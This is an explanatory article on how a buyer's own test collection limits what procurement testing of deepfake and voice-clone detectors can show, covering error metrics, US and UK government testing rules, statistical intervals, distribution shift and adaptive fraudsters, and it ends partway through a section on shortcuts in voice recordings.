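# How the buyer's own test collection limits what a procurement evaluation can reveal

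## What a procurement test is and who supplies its examples

A procurement evaluation is the testing that a buyer does or commissions to decide whether to buy or keep a product. Buyers of AI security products rely heavily on it because vendors usually keep their code secret and buyers learn little from a short trial beyond whether the software runs. Many of these products are detectors, which score how likely an input is to be fake or hostile. Others are safeguards that contain a detector, such as a filter that stops dangerous requests before a chatbot answers them. Testers usually run either kind of product on hundreds or thousands of examples whose correct labels they already know, then count the mistakes. These labeled examples, both genuine and hostile, make up the test collection.

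A hypothetical retail bank lets customers move money by telephone, and fraudsters have started calling it with cloned voices. They take a short sample of a customer's speech, perhaps from a video or a voicemail greeting, and feed it to a generator, a tool or model that produces fake images, video or speech. The generator then turns whatever text they type into speech in that customer's voice. Three vendors each offer the bank a detector that analyses the audio of each call and returns a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for speech that is more likely to be synthetic. The bank's fraud team has to recommend which one to buy.

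### How a test scores a detector

The team puts together 1,200 recordings. Of these, 1,000 are genuine calls from the bank's archive, and 200 are clones that staff made with four cloning tools, fifty clips per tool. The team labels each recording as genuine or cloned and keeps the labels to itself. It then runs the whole set through the first vendor's detector and gets back one score for each recording.

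Scores alone don't decide anything. The bank also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm, and each choice produces its own mixture of errors. The miss rate is the share of attacks that the detector lets through at a given threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine inputs that it flags at that threshold. For the first vendor the results might look like this:

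| Threshold | Clones let through (of 200) | Miss rate | Genuine calls flagged (of 1,000) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 5% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3% | 30 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2% | 50 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold catches more clones and annoys more customers. Only a better detector can improve both columns at once.

Vendors and researchers often prefer a single figure that doesn't depend on the buyer's choice of threshold. One is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. In the table, it is 3%, at a threshold of 0.6. Another is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three clones score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two genuine calls score 0.5 and 0.1. The clone scores higher in five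 of the six possible pairs of a clone and a genuine call, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The bank can use these figures to rank products, but not to predict how a product will perform at the threshold the bank sets. Two detectors with the same equal error rate can have quite different miss rates at a false alarm rate of 2%, which may be the most the call centre can handle.

The proportion of clones in the collection also matters, because it largely determines the share of alarms that are correct, a figure a vendor may advertise. At the 0.7 threshold the detector raised 210 alarms in the test, and 190 of them were for real clones, so about nine alarms in ten were correct. If the bank takes 10,000 calls a day and ten of them are clones, the same detector with the same error rates would flag about 200 genuine customers and nine or ten fraudsters, so fewer than one alarm in twenty would be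 correct.

Products on the market force buyers to choose between the two errors. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran a Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which a Maryland facility tested seven anonymised products that check identity documents. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one vendor met the target for false acceptances (misses) and another met the target for false rejections (false alarms), but no product met both.

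Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, had professional investigators try six public tools on authentic, tampered and AI-generated images. The forensic analysis platforms caught most of the fakes but also flagged a lot of genuine pictures, while the AI classifiers flagged few genuine pictures but missed many fakes. The investigators did better than any of the tools. Some of the contrast between the two types of tool could come from where each tool's makers had set the threshold. An AUC for each tool would help to distinguish a cautious setting from a poor detector.

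### Who can supply the examples

All of these numbers depend on which recordings are in the collection. The vendor, the buyer, a neutral laboratory or, in a sense, the attacker could have supplied them.

The vendor has the most examples and knows the product best. Its engineers know which generators they trained the detector on and very likely know some that still get past it. The vendor also wants the sale. Its collection can make the product look better than it is even if nobody cheats, because engineers build a detector against the fakes they have, and those same fakes are the easiest to use when a customer asks for a demonstration. If some of the clips were also used in training, the score partly reflects the detector's memory of those clips.

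The bank wants a correct decision, but also a quick and cheap one. Its best examples are of genuine speech, because its archive contains the accents, bad lines and compressed telephone sound that the detector will have to handle. It knows much less about attacks. It may have recordings of past frauds, but only those that somebody noticed, and its staff can make other examples only with the tools they have heard of.

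A neutral laboratory can run many products through the same test and keep the test examples secret from all the developers. Such examples are called sequestered data. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* describes a public contest that worked this way, with 337 participants and 57 entries on the final leaderboard. Entrants built their detectors first, then had 24 hours to run them on an unknown, unlabelled test set, which left little room for tuning a detector to the test. The organisers had included both common and uncommon kinds of image degradation in the set.

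The laboratory wants a fair comparison, which is not quite what the bank wants. The collection for the 2025 DHS rally included identity documents from Maryland and California, so a buyer whose customers carry other documents has to guess how well the results apply. Anonymity is a more basic obstacle, since buyers can't tell which product each result belongs to. DHS has since introduced deepfake testing in the rally's second round and plans to publish named results in the third, according to Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.

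The remaining possible supplier is the attacker, who alone knows which tool the next fraudulent call will use. Attackers have no reason to donate samples, so the bank gets their examples late, after it has lost money. Many are also adaptive attackers, who change their methods in response to the defence, so the samples that do arrive may show a technique that its inventor has already dropped. As a substitute, a buyer can hire a red team to attack the system and find its failures, but a red team works for a fee and to a deadline, constraints that a thief doesn't have.

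### The US federal rule on test data

The US government favors having the buyer supply the examples. Its rule is in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also known as M-25-22, a memorandum issued on 3 April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how federal agencies spend and manage. The memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days after that date, or from the end of September 2025, and renewals of older contracts after the same point. It exempts the intelligence agencies, national security systems and ordinary commercial software with some AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. A private bank does not have to follow the memorandum, but it is a convenient statement of what a careful buyer might do.

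OMB requires agencies to use data they have defined, such as their own validation and testing datasets, when they independently evaluate whether a system is fit for purpose. It also recommends, but does not require, that the data be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data the system will handle in deployment.

OMB placed this passage among the contract terms for monitoring a product after award. Its wording on testing before award is looser. Agencies must test proposed solutions "to the greatest extent practicable" and should consider building a test environment on their own networks, but that section doesn't specify whose data they should use. Since the data rule covers "any independent evaluations", it seems natural to apply it before purchase too, though an agency pressed for time could read the text differently. Agencies may also let the vendor do the testing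 "when most appropriate". They must then monitor it closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

All three parts have good reasons behind them. Suppose the first vendor obtained the bank's 200 clones in advance. Its engineers could add them to the training data, and the detector would learn to recognise those clips, or the quirks of those four tools, without getting any better at recognising clones in general. The miss rate on the test would fall, but the bank would be no safer. Something similar can happen in good faith if the engineers try a dozen versions of the detector and submit whichever does best on the buyer's clips.

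Keeping the test data similar to real inputs guards against distribution shift, a difference between the mix of inputs in the test and the mix in use. For example, a voice detector might depend on high frequencies that a telephone line removes. A test on the bank's own calls would expose that weakness, while clean studio speech would hide it. It is also reasonable for the buyer to define the data, and so decide which errors the test should be able to find, because the buyer bears the consequences of the errors.

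Keeping test clips secret from a vendor is difficult because many vendors run their detectors on their own servers. A bank that tests one of these products has to send the vendor its clips, even if it withholds the labels. The test environment that OMB suggests would avoid this if the vendor agrees to install the product there. OMB also requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. Such a term protects the data less than never handing over the files, but it gives the buyer a remedy if the vendor breaks it.

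A deeper difficulty is similarity to deployment data, which the bank can expect from its genuine calls but not from its cloned ones. Next year's genuine callers will mostly be this year's customers, on much the same telephones, so a thousand archived calls are a decent sample of them. Next year's clones will come from whatever tool the fraudsters prefer by then. The bank, the vendor and the laboratory have no samples of those attacks, and even the attackers may not, since the tool may not exist yet. When it arrives, it will probably be an unseen generator, one whose output was not in the detector's training data. Keeping the collection secret doesn't help, because the attacks in it are still old ones.

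An agency could therefore comply fully with the rule and still test only against past examples. The rule allows this mainly because OMB wrote it for AI purchases in general. For most purchases the problem is mild. Nobody alters the forms at a benefits office to confuse the software that sorts them, for example. But people do try to evade detectors, and the memorandum contains very little about such opponents. It mentions red-teaming in a footnote, as an example of general standards work outside its scope. OMB did promise separate "playbooks" for particular types of AI, including biometrics, and these would be a sensible place to address evasion.

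Under the rule, the data an agency has "defined" can also include data it doesn't already own. If the bank adopted the same principle, it could specify clones made by outsiders with tools released in the past month, and pay somebody to produce them. Those clones would not be a sample of next year's attacks either, but they would come closer to one than clones made with four tools that the fraud team already knew.

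OMB does not appear to have amended the memorandum since. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing for the federal government, still cited it in the spring in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD's catalogue entry dated 3 July, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), describes the memorandum without mentioning any change.

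Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA has meanwhile issued a revised version of its own clause as a deviation from its acquisition regulations, effective 19 October 2026. The clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations through formal rulemaking, which would include another public comment period. It reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses. This gives the buyer more power to test, but the wording concerns language models and would not obviously cover a voice-clone detector.

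### Shared testing for buyers

Few buyers have the staff to do all this alone, and governments have begun to offer help. In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try AI models from several companies. GSA described it as an evaluation suite where agencies could measure performance and find a system's strengths and limits before deciding what to buy. According to FedTech (2025), it includes a console for controlling access and evaluating models.

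On 18 March 2026, GSA signed an agreement about the platform with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that measures the capabilities and security of leading AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes plans for guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools that agencies can use to measure its performance afterwards. GSA's announcement also lists help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, hands-on testing within real federal workflows, and checklists that other agencies can use. This help with method should make agencies better at testing, but an agency that wants to test a detector still has to find its own attacks.

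GSA's USAi platform is not set up to pool agencies' test examples. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said in February that the data agencies use in their pilots stays completely private to each agency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). GSA looks at which agencies adopt which tools, for what purposes and with what effect. This privacy suits a buyer that wants to keep its test collection secret, but it also means that when one agency encounters a new kind of attack, the platform does not automatically warn the others.

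Whitman also promised a public report on the first six months of USAi, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. GSA has since begun charging for the service. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), a GSA official argues that it is worth paying for because GSA handles acquisition and testing, so agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key". This argument is in some tension with M-25-22. Central testing avoids a great deal of duplicated work, but a central tester doesn't know each agency's inputs, and an agency that relies on central testing alone has not tested the product on data it defined.

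The UK has begun developing an evaluation closer to what the bank needs. On 5 February 2026, ministers announced a deepfake detection evaluation framework that would set consistent standards for assessing all types of detection tools and test leading products against sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* attributes the urgency to the rise in deepfakes shared, from 500,000 in 2023 to an estimated eight million in 2025. The Home Office is working on the framework with several other departments and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, published two weeks later, adds that the results will set new standards for industry once the work is complete.

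The government funded a Deepfake Detection Challenge alongside the framework. CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* describes it as a combination of benchmark testing and a live event in January. Microsoft hosted the four-day event, where more than 350 participants, including INTERPOL and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, tried to distinguish real, fake and partly manipulated recordings. The scenarios included impersonation, organised crime and election security.

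Neither government account gives scores for any product, and no results from the framework seem to have been published since. On 1 December ministers rejected a ban on AI deepfakes of politicians. According to *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026), their position is that there is no failsafe way to tell when AI has made content. A bank choosing a voice-clone detector this winter can use the framework's list of threats, but it will have to rely largely on its own 1,200 recordings for measurements.

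## What a test result says about attacks outside the collection

A test collection holds a sample of genuine calls and a sample of cloned ones. The two samples support different conclusions because the bank can draw genuine calls at random from its own traffic but can't draw clones from next year's attacks. Both results are percentages calculated the same way, so they look equally reliable.

Suppose the fraud team expands its set of clones to 600, with 100 from each of six cloning tools, and runs them through the second vendor's detector along with 1,000 genuine calls. At the vendor's recommended threshold, the detector lets through 12 clones, a miss rate of 2%, and flags 10 genuine calls, a false alarm rate of 1%.

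### Genuine calls

A different thousand calls would have produced a slightly different count, so the 1% is an estimate. The 95% confidence interval, which expresses this uncertainty, runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the team drew a fresh thousand calls many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The choice of interval formula matters when errors are few. The textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of examples. If a detector makes no mistakes, p is 0 and the interval has zero width, as if the buyer had proved the detector perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions per test, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the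 time, and they did worse on smaller tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistical software computes. The bank's range of 0.5% to 1.8% is a Wilson interval.

The bank can expect roughly this false alarm rate in use if its genuine traffic stays much the same. A detector gives honest callers no reason to change how they talk. The rate could still move if the bank adopted a phone app that compresses speech differently, or bought a competitor whose customers have other accents. The team can check for such a change at any time by drawing another large sample. With 10,000 calls and 100 false alarms, the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. The measured rate may be slightly too high if the archive contains clones nobody noticed. If one call in 1,000 is a clone, a sample of 1,000 calls probably includes about one, and if the detector flags it, the team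 will count a correct alarm as a false one.

### Clones from a tool the bank didn't test

The team can also compute a confidence interval for the miss rate. The Clopper-Pearson method, which tends to give slightly wide intervals, puts the rate between about 1.0% and 3.5%. This interval is valid for further clips from the same six tools in the same proportions.

The trouble starts when the proportions change. A miss rate is a weighted average of the detector's miss rates on each tool, and the weights are the shares of attacks made with each one. Suppose that, a year later, 40% of the clones reaching the bank come from a new tool that gets past the detector half the time, while the other 60% resemble the test collection. The miss rate is then

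0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 50% = 21.2%

which is six times the upper end of the interval. At ten clones a day, the bank goes from missing one every five days to missing about two a day. Nothing was wrong with the test or with the arithmetic. The interval covers the luck of the draw among clips, and the bank lost its money to a tool that was never in the draw.

Even if the new tool accounts for a little over 3% of attacks rather than 40%, the true miss rate is above 3.5%. Making more clips with the original six tools would, in a sense, make this worse, because the interval would tighten around 2% and a smaller share of attacks from the new tool would put the true miss rate outside it.

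### Six generators, not 600 clips

The interval is narrow because the formula treats the 600 clips as independent. But clips from one generator tend to share its quirks, so a detector that catches one will often catch the rest. For predicting performance on new generators, the bank's sample size is much closer to six than to 600.

Statisticians call groups of related observations clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addresses the same problem in language model benchmarks, which may include many questions about one passage of text. A cluster counts as a single observation if its scores are perfectly correlated, and as one observation per question if they are uncorrelated. Most real cases fall in between. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the clusters tripled the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate is likely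 to be from the truth.

The effect on the bank's result depends on how the 12 misses were spread across the six tools. If all of them came from one tool, Miller's formula gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, against 0.6 for the ordinary formula. The 95% interval then runs from −1.6% to 5.6%, which includes impossible negative miss rates. If each tool accounted for two misses, Miller's formula gives a standard error of practically zero. Neither result is usable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals adjusted for clusters also contained the true value less often than they should when data were scarce, and six clusters are very few.

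The test data can't settle whether the bank should count clips or generators. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision depends on how the sample was collected, and in particular on whether the population of interest contains clusters that the sample lacks. The bank could reasonably count clips if its six tools were the only cloning tools in the world, but others exist, so it should count generators.

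US government guidance now includes a similar distinction. NIST's *New Report* (2026) introduces a publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, written partly for procurers. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one. The bank could see the same result when it compares vendors. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, and a new cloning tool may produce attacks unlike any in the bank's collection.

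A tool defeats the detector here if at least half of its clones get through. None of the six tools did. The calculation most generous to the bank assumes, unrealistically, that the team drew those six at random from all the tools that fraudsters might use. If a share p of all tools would defeat the detector, the chance that none of the six would is (1 − p)⁶. That chance drops to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. So at 95% confidence, this result is compatible with more than a third of all tools defeating the detector.

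| Tools drawn at random, none of which defeats the detector | Share of all tools that might still defeat it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Quality engineers use the same calculation to test manufactured parts. Quality Digest gives it as n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence required, R is the reliability to be shown and n is the number of trials that must all succeed. With C and R both set at 95%, n is 59. Nuclear safety analysts also run a simulation 59 times to obtain a limit that should cover 95% of outcomes. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that limits from so few runs tend to be considerably too cautious. The bank's 39% may be too cautious as well. The real share could be 2%, but six tools are too few to show it.

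With the same 600 clips, the bank would learn more about new generators by taking ten clips from each of sixty tools than a hundred from each of six. The sixty tools would still not be a random sample. Analysts running a simulation choose the range of inputs to sample from, but nobody has a list of the tools that fraudsters will use. A buyer's staff will also tend to pick well-known tools, which the vendor is most likely to have trained on. Several tools may run on the same underlying model, so sixty tools may amount to fewer than sixty independent trials. Even an accurate estimate of the share of tools detected would not give the share of attacks detected, because fraudsters will not use all the tools equally.

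### A bound on error under distribution shift

Theorists have asked whether anyone can set an upper limit in advance on a classifier's error when its inputs change. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard result. Its running example is a spam filter that a company has trained on its current users' email and wants to give to a new user. The current users' email is the source and the new user's email is the target. In the bank's case, the source is the test collection and the target is next year's calls.

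The theorem holds for every classifier in some class, for instance every detector that one could get by adjusting the settings of a given design. With a probability that the analyst chooses,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + sampling term + λ

Suppose the source and target are each half genuine calls and half clones, with the same kind of genuine calls in both. The source's clones come from the six tools, while the target's follow next year's mix, in which 40% come from the new tool.

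The source error is the share of recordings the detector gets wrong in the test. It is 1.5%, the average of the 2% miss rate and the 1% false alarm rate.

The distance measures how much the source and target recordings can differ in ways that affect detectors of this class. Any two detectors in the class disagree on some share of the recordings in each set. The distance is twice the largest gap between the source share and the target share for any pair. It is zero if every pair disagrees equally often in both sets, and it cannot exceed 2. In the example, clips from the new tool make up 20% of the target and none of the source. If some pair of detectors disagrees on exactly those clips, half the distance is 20 percentage points.

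λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single detector in the class can achieve. It is small if one detector could handle both the old clones and the new ones. If no detector of this design can tell the new tool's speech from a real customer's, λ is large, and a good score on the old clones is no reason to expect a good score on the new ones.

The bound holds because a detector that does well on the source must mostly agree there with the best joint detector, which also does well on the source. The distance limits how much more often the two can disagree on the target, and λ accounts for the joint detector's own mistakes. In the bank's example, the bound is 21.5% plus λ and the sampling term. The actual error is 11.1%, the average of the 21.2% miss rate and the 1% false alarm rate. The bound is higher because it must allow for every clone from the new tool getting through.

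The sampling term accounts for the error in estimating the distance from a limited number of recordings. It equals 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m], where m is the number of recordings from each side, δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of detectors is. For a rigid class with v = 10, 600 recordings from each side and δ at 5%, the term is nearly 2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee rules out no error rate at that sample size. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about two million recordings from each side, and modern detectors are far more flexible than this class. The theorem helps show what a prediction would depend on, but the bank could hardly use it to calculate one.

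The main obstacle is the distance between the source and the target. Ben-David and colleagues describe a practical way to estimate such a distance, which is to pool recordings from both and train a classifier to tell which side each came from. The two sides are close if the classifier does no better than chance, and far apart if it separates them easily. The recordings don't have to be labeled as genuine or fake. This is convenient for the spam filter, because the new user's mail is available even if nobody has sorted it. The bank could use the same method to compare this month's genuine calls with last year's. But the method needs recordings from the target, and the bank doesn't yet have any of next year's clones.

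Estimating λ is even harder. It usually requires at least some *labelled* examples from the target, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).

No formula applied to the test result can show how the detector will perform against attacks outside the collection. Fraudsters might keep using the six tools, or they might all move to something that defeats the detector every time. The bank's collection is the same in both cases, so the test result is too. To judge which will happen, the bank needs other information, such as knowledge of how cloning tools develop or fresh samples of attacks.

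### Fraudsters who react to the detector

The discussion so far has assumed that the new tool appeared by chance. A chance change in the tools people use might just as well make clones easier to catch as harder. Fraudsters, however, choose their tools, and they have a reason to choose ones that evade detection.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant starts with an input and may change it before Jury classifies it, with a penalty that depends on the change. In the paper's introductory example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts admitting pupils based on how many books they have at home. Parents can then improve their children's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

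In the model, Contestant's payoff is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it gains from any change that turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. At the bank, if a successful fraudulent call brings in £5,000 more than a blocked one, a fraudster will pay up to £5,000 to replace a clone that gets caught with one that doesn't. Switching to another cloning tool will usually cost far less.

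The miss rate can rise even if fraudsters use only tools in the bank's own collection. Suppose again that all 12 misses came from one of the six tools, so the detector missed 12% of that tool's clones and none of the others'. If fraudsters work out which tool it is and all switch to it, the miss rate rises from 2% to 12%.

The model assumes that Contestant knows the classifier exactly, and the bank could object that fraudsters don't get to see its detector. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary but don't regard it as a robust defence, because details leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. A fraudster who can call again after being blocked is well placed to do this. The model is therefore a worst case, but perhaps not a very unlikely one.

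The researchers also tested their approach on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. For each of 15 features, they roughly estimated how much a spammer would lose by changing it. Removing a web address loses a lot, because the address is often the point of the message, while adding words loses little. A classifier that used these estimates outperformed a standard one even when spammers did only a little gaming and the estimates were partly wrong. The spam was real, but the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing them, so the experiment supports the model's logic more than it measures actual spammers' behavior. For a bank, a faint buzz left by one cloning tool is like the word count, since the fraudster loses nothing by removing it. A request to send money to a new account is more like the web address, because the fraud depends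 on it.

Even a vendor that knows the costs may be unable to compute the best detector in advance. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for some kinds of cost, including those in the book example, but proved that for general costs even closely approximating the optimum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima, which are classifiers that no small adjustment would improve. No polynomial-time method can find one in general, unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same. These are worst-case results, and a particular vendor's problem may be easier.

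### How buying the detector changes the attacks

A more general theory, performative prediction, covers any case in which using a model changes the data it is later applied to. Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews the work since. In one of the review's examples, a traffic service forecasts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and it fills up.

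The main device in the theory is a distribution map, which assigns to each model the mix of inputs that would result from deploying it. The error that matters to a buyer is the new model's error on the mix that the new model itself brings about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split it into two parts:

error after deployment = error on current data + change in error caused by deployment

They call this a tautology, which it is, but it shows what a procurement test leaves out. The bank's clips represent, at best, what fraudsters do while the bank has no detector. The test estimates the error on current data, which is 2% for the clones. If fraudsters take up the new tool *because* the bank has installed the detector, deployment causes the remaining 19.2 percentage points of the 21.2%, and no test on today's clips can measure that change.

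When the bank compares vendors, the product with the lowest miss rate in its test may not have the lowest a year later, particularly if many other banks also buy it and fraudsters concentrate on getting past it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that existing data in general provide no information about how a different model would perform once deployed.

The obvious remedy is for the vendor to keep retraining on recent attacks, and there is some theoretical support for this. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data move for a given change in the model, β is how strongly a change in the data affects the training signal, and γ is how sharply the model's error rises as its settings move away from the best ones. Each round of retraining then multiplies the remaining distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If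 that ratio is a half, five rounds leave at most about 3% of the original distance.

Fraudsters may well not respond smoothly to changes in the detector. A small change could send all of them to another tool overnight. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this as the main difference between performative prediction, which relies on smooth responses, and strategic classification, which starts from what each person stands to gain. Strategic classification seems to describe fraud better. Even where retraining does settle, it settles on a model that looks best on the data it has itself produced, so a different detector might still do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers.

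Deployment can also help the bank, because some fraudsters will give up or try another bank. Those who keep calling are the ones with better tools, so the miss rate could rise even as the number of successful frauds falls. A bank that judges its purchase by losses might therefore be content with a high miss rate.

### Alarms when attacks are rare

Once the detector is running, the bank can learn little from its alarms about whether the test result still holds, because at one clone in every 1,000 calls most alarms are false, as they were for the first vendor's detector. In 100,000 calls, the second vendor's detector raises 98 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct.

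If the miss rate rises to 21.2%, the detector raises about 79 correct alarms and the same 999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct falls from 9% to about 7%. On a day with 10,000 calls, total alarms drop from about 110 to about 108. The count already varies by ten or so from day to day, so no one in the call centre is likely to notice the drop, even though the bank is now missing ten times as many clones.

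Because clones are so rare, it would also be hard to replace the collection with real attacks. A random sample of 1,000 calls contains about one clone. To collect 600 clones by random sampling, the team would have to establish whether each of about 600,000 calls was a clone, which is all of the bank's traffic for two months. The team can't keep only the calls that the detector flags, because that would leave out every clone the detector missed.

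The false alarm rate is much easier to work on. For half of the alarms to be correct at 98% detection, the detector could flag only about one genuine call in 1,000, a tenth of its present rate. If a vendor offered such a product, the bank could test it on roughly 3,000 genuine calls chosen at random from its own archive, which is about as many as it takes in a morning. If the detector raised no alarms, the result would support the vendor's claim at 95% confidence.

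## Assembling the test collection and finding what it lacks

The bank can draw genuine calls at random from its archive, but the fraud team has to collect clones from public datasets, the bank's own fraud files, clips that staff make and samples from vendors. Each source leaves out different attacks.

### Where the clones can come from

Public datasets are large, usually free and already labelled, and one download can include samples from more cloning tools than the bank's staff could learn to use in a year. But vendors can download the same files, and some train on them without meaning to. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe a detector that their company, BitMind, trains on continuously scraped material. Before testing it on well-known face-swap videos, they compared frames from those videos with the training data using perceptual hashes, short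 fingerprints that resizing or recompressing a file barely changes. One dataset had no matches, but the Celeb-DF family of celebrity videos had some. Putting the matching clips back into the test changed the AUC by at most 0.017, so the overlap had little effect on the score in this case.

The bank could ask its three vendors for a similar check, but it would have to trust their answers because it can't see their training data. The check would also find only copies of the test clips, not other clips from the same generators. Training on those other clips is probably the more common reason that results on a public dataset overstate a product's performance.

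A public dataset can also be too easy. BitMind's image detector had an AUC of 0.9999 on GenImage, a large academic dataset from 2023, and 0.915 on images that had circulated on social media in 2024. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 99.9% of the fakes in GenImage and 58% of those from social media. Miyachi and Uys found no overlap between GenImage and their training data, so training on the test images doesn't explain the gap.

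The bank's fraud files contain the attacks most like those it wants to stop, but only the ones the bank discovered. Suppose fraudsters made 100 calls with each of two cloning tools, and the bank discovered 80 of the calls made with the first and 10 of those made with the second. The second tool would account for half of the attacks but only a ninth of those on file. A detector that missed every clone from that tool and caught all the others would have a miss rate of 11% on the file and 50% on the real attacks. If an older detector caught most of the attacks on file, new products that work the same way will also have an advantage in the test. Complaints from customers who lost money are especially valuable because they add attacks that got past every check.

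Staff can make voice clones as needed and know exactly how they made them. But they will tend to favour well-known tools, keep the default settings, and stop once a clip sounds convincing to a colleague. A fraudster, by contrast, has a reason to keep adjusting the clone after a call gets blocked.

A vendor's own samples tend to make its product look better than it is, so they are mostly useful for checking that the software works. The bank could instead ask all three vendors for clones and score each product only on the other two vendors' samples, which would give each vendor a reason to send difficult ones. Somebody at the bank would have to listen to the clips first, since a clip can be difficult merely because it is too garbled for any fraudster to use.

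### The Workado case

Vendors also offer accuracy figures from tests that someone else ran. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, took action over one such figure. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers and other writers. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

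According to the FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company did not build or train its AI-detection model but used a free one that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture, and published all the results online. Workado based its claim on the academic results alone and ran no tests on the kind of text its customers submitted. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written items.

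The FTC's press release gives 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text and says it did no better than a coin toss. According to the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the tool caught. A coin toss would catch half of the AI text but would also flag half of the human text. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the tool flagged only about 4% of the human ones. It would still be a poor detector, but a flag would be some evidence that a text was written by AI.

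Workado settled, and after a public comment period the FTC voted 3–0 to approve an order against the company. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. The order binds only Workado, but the bank can ask any vendor which examples an advertised figure is based on. Workado's figure came from the students' tests, which may have been sound. The error was applying a result for research abstracts to marketing copy.

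### Shortcuts in voice recordings

A collection can include the right attacks and still give a misleading result if the fakes and the genuine items differ in some irrelevant way. Researchers call such a difference a shortcut when a detector relies on it. The bank's first 1,200 recordings may well have had one, because the genuine calls had come down a telephone line into the bank's recorder, while staff could have saved the clones straight from a laptop. In that case, a detector could separate the two perfectly by recognising telephone sound.

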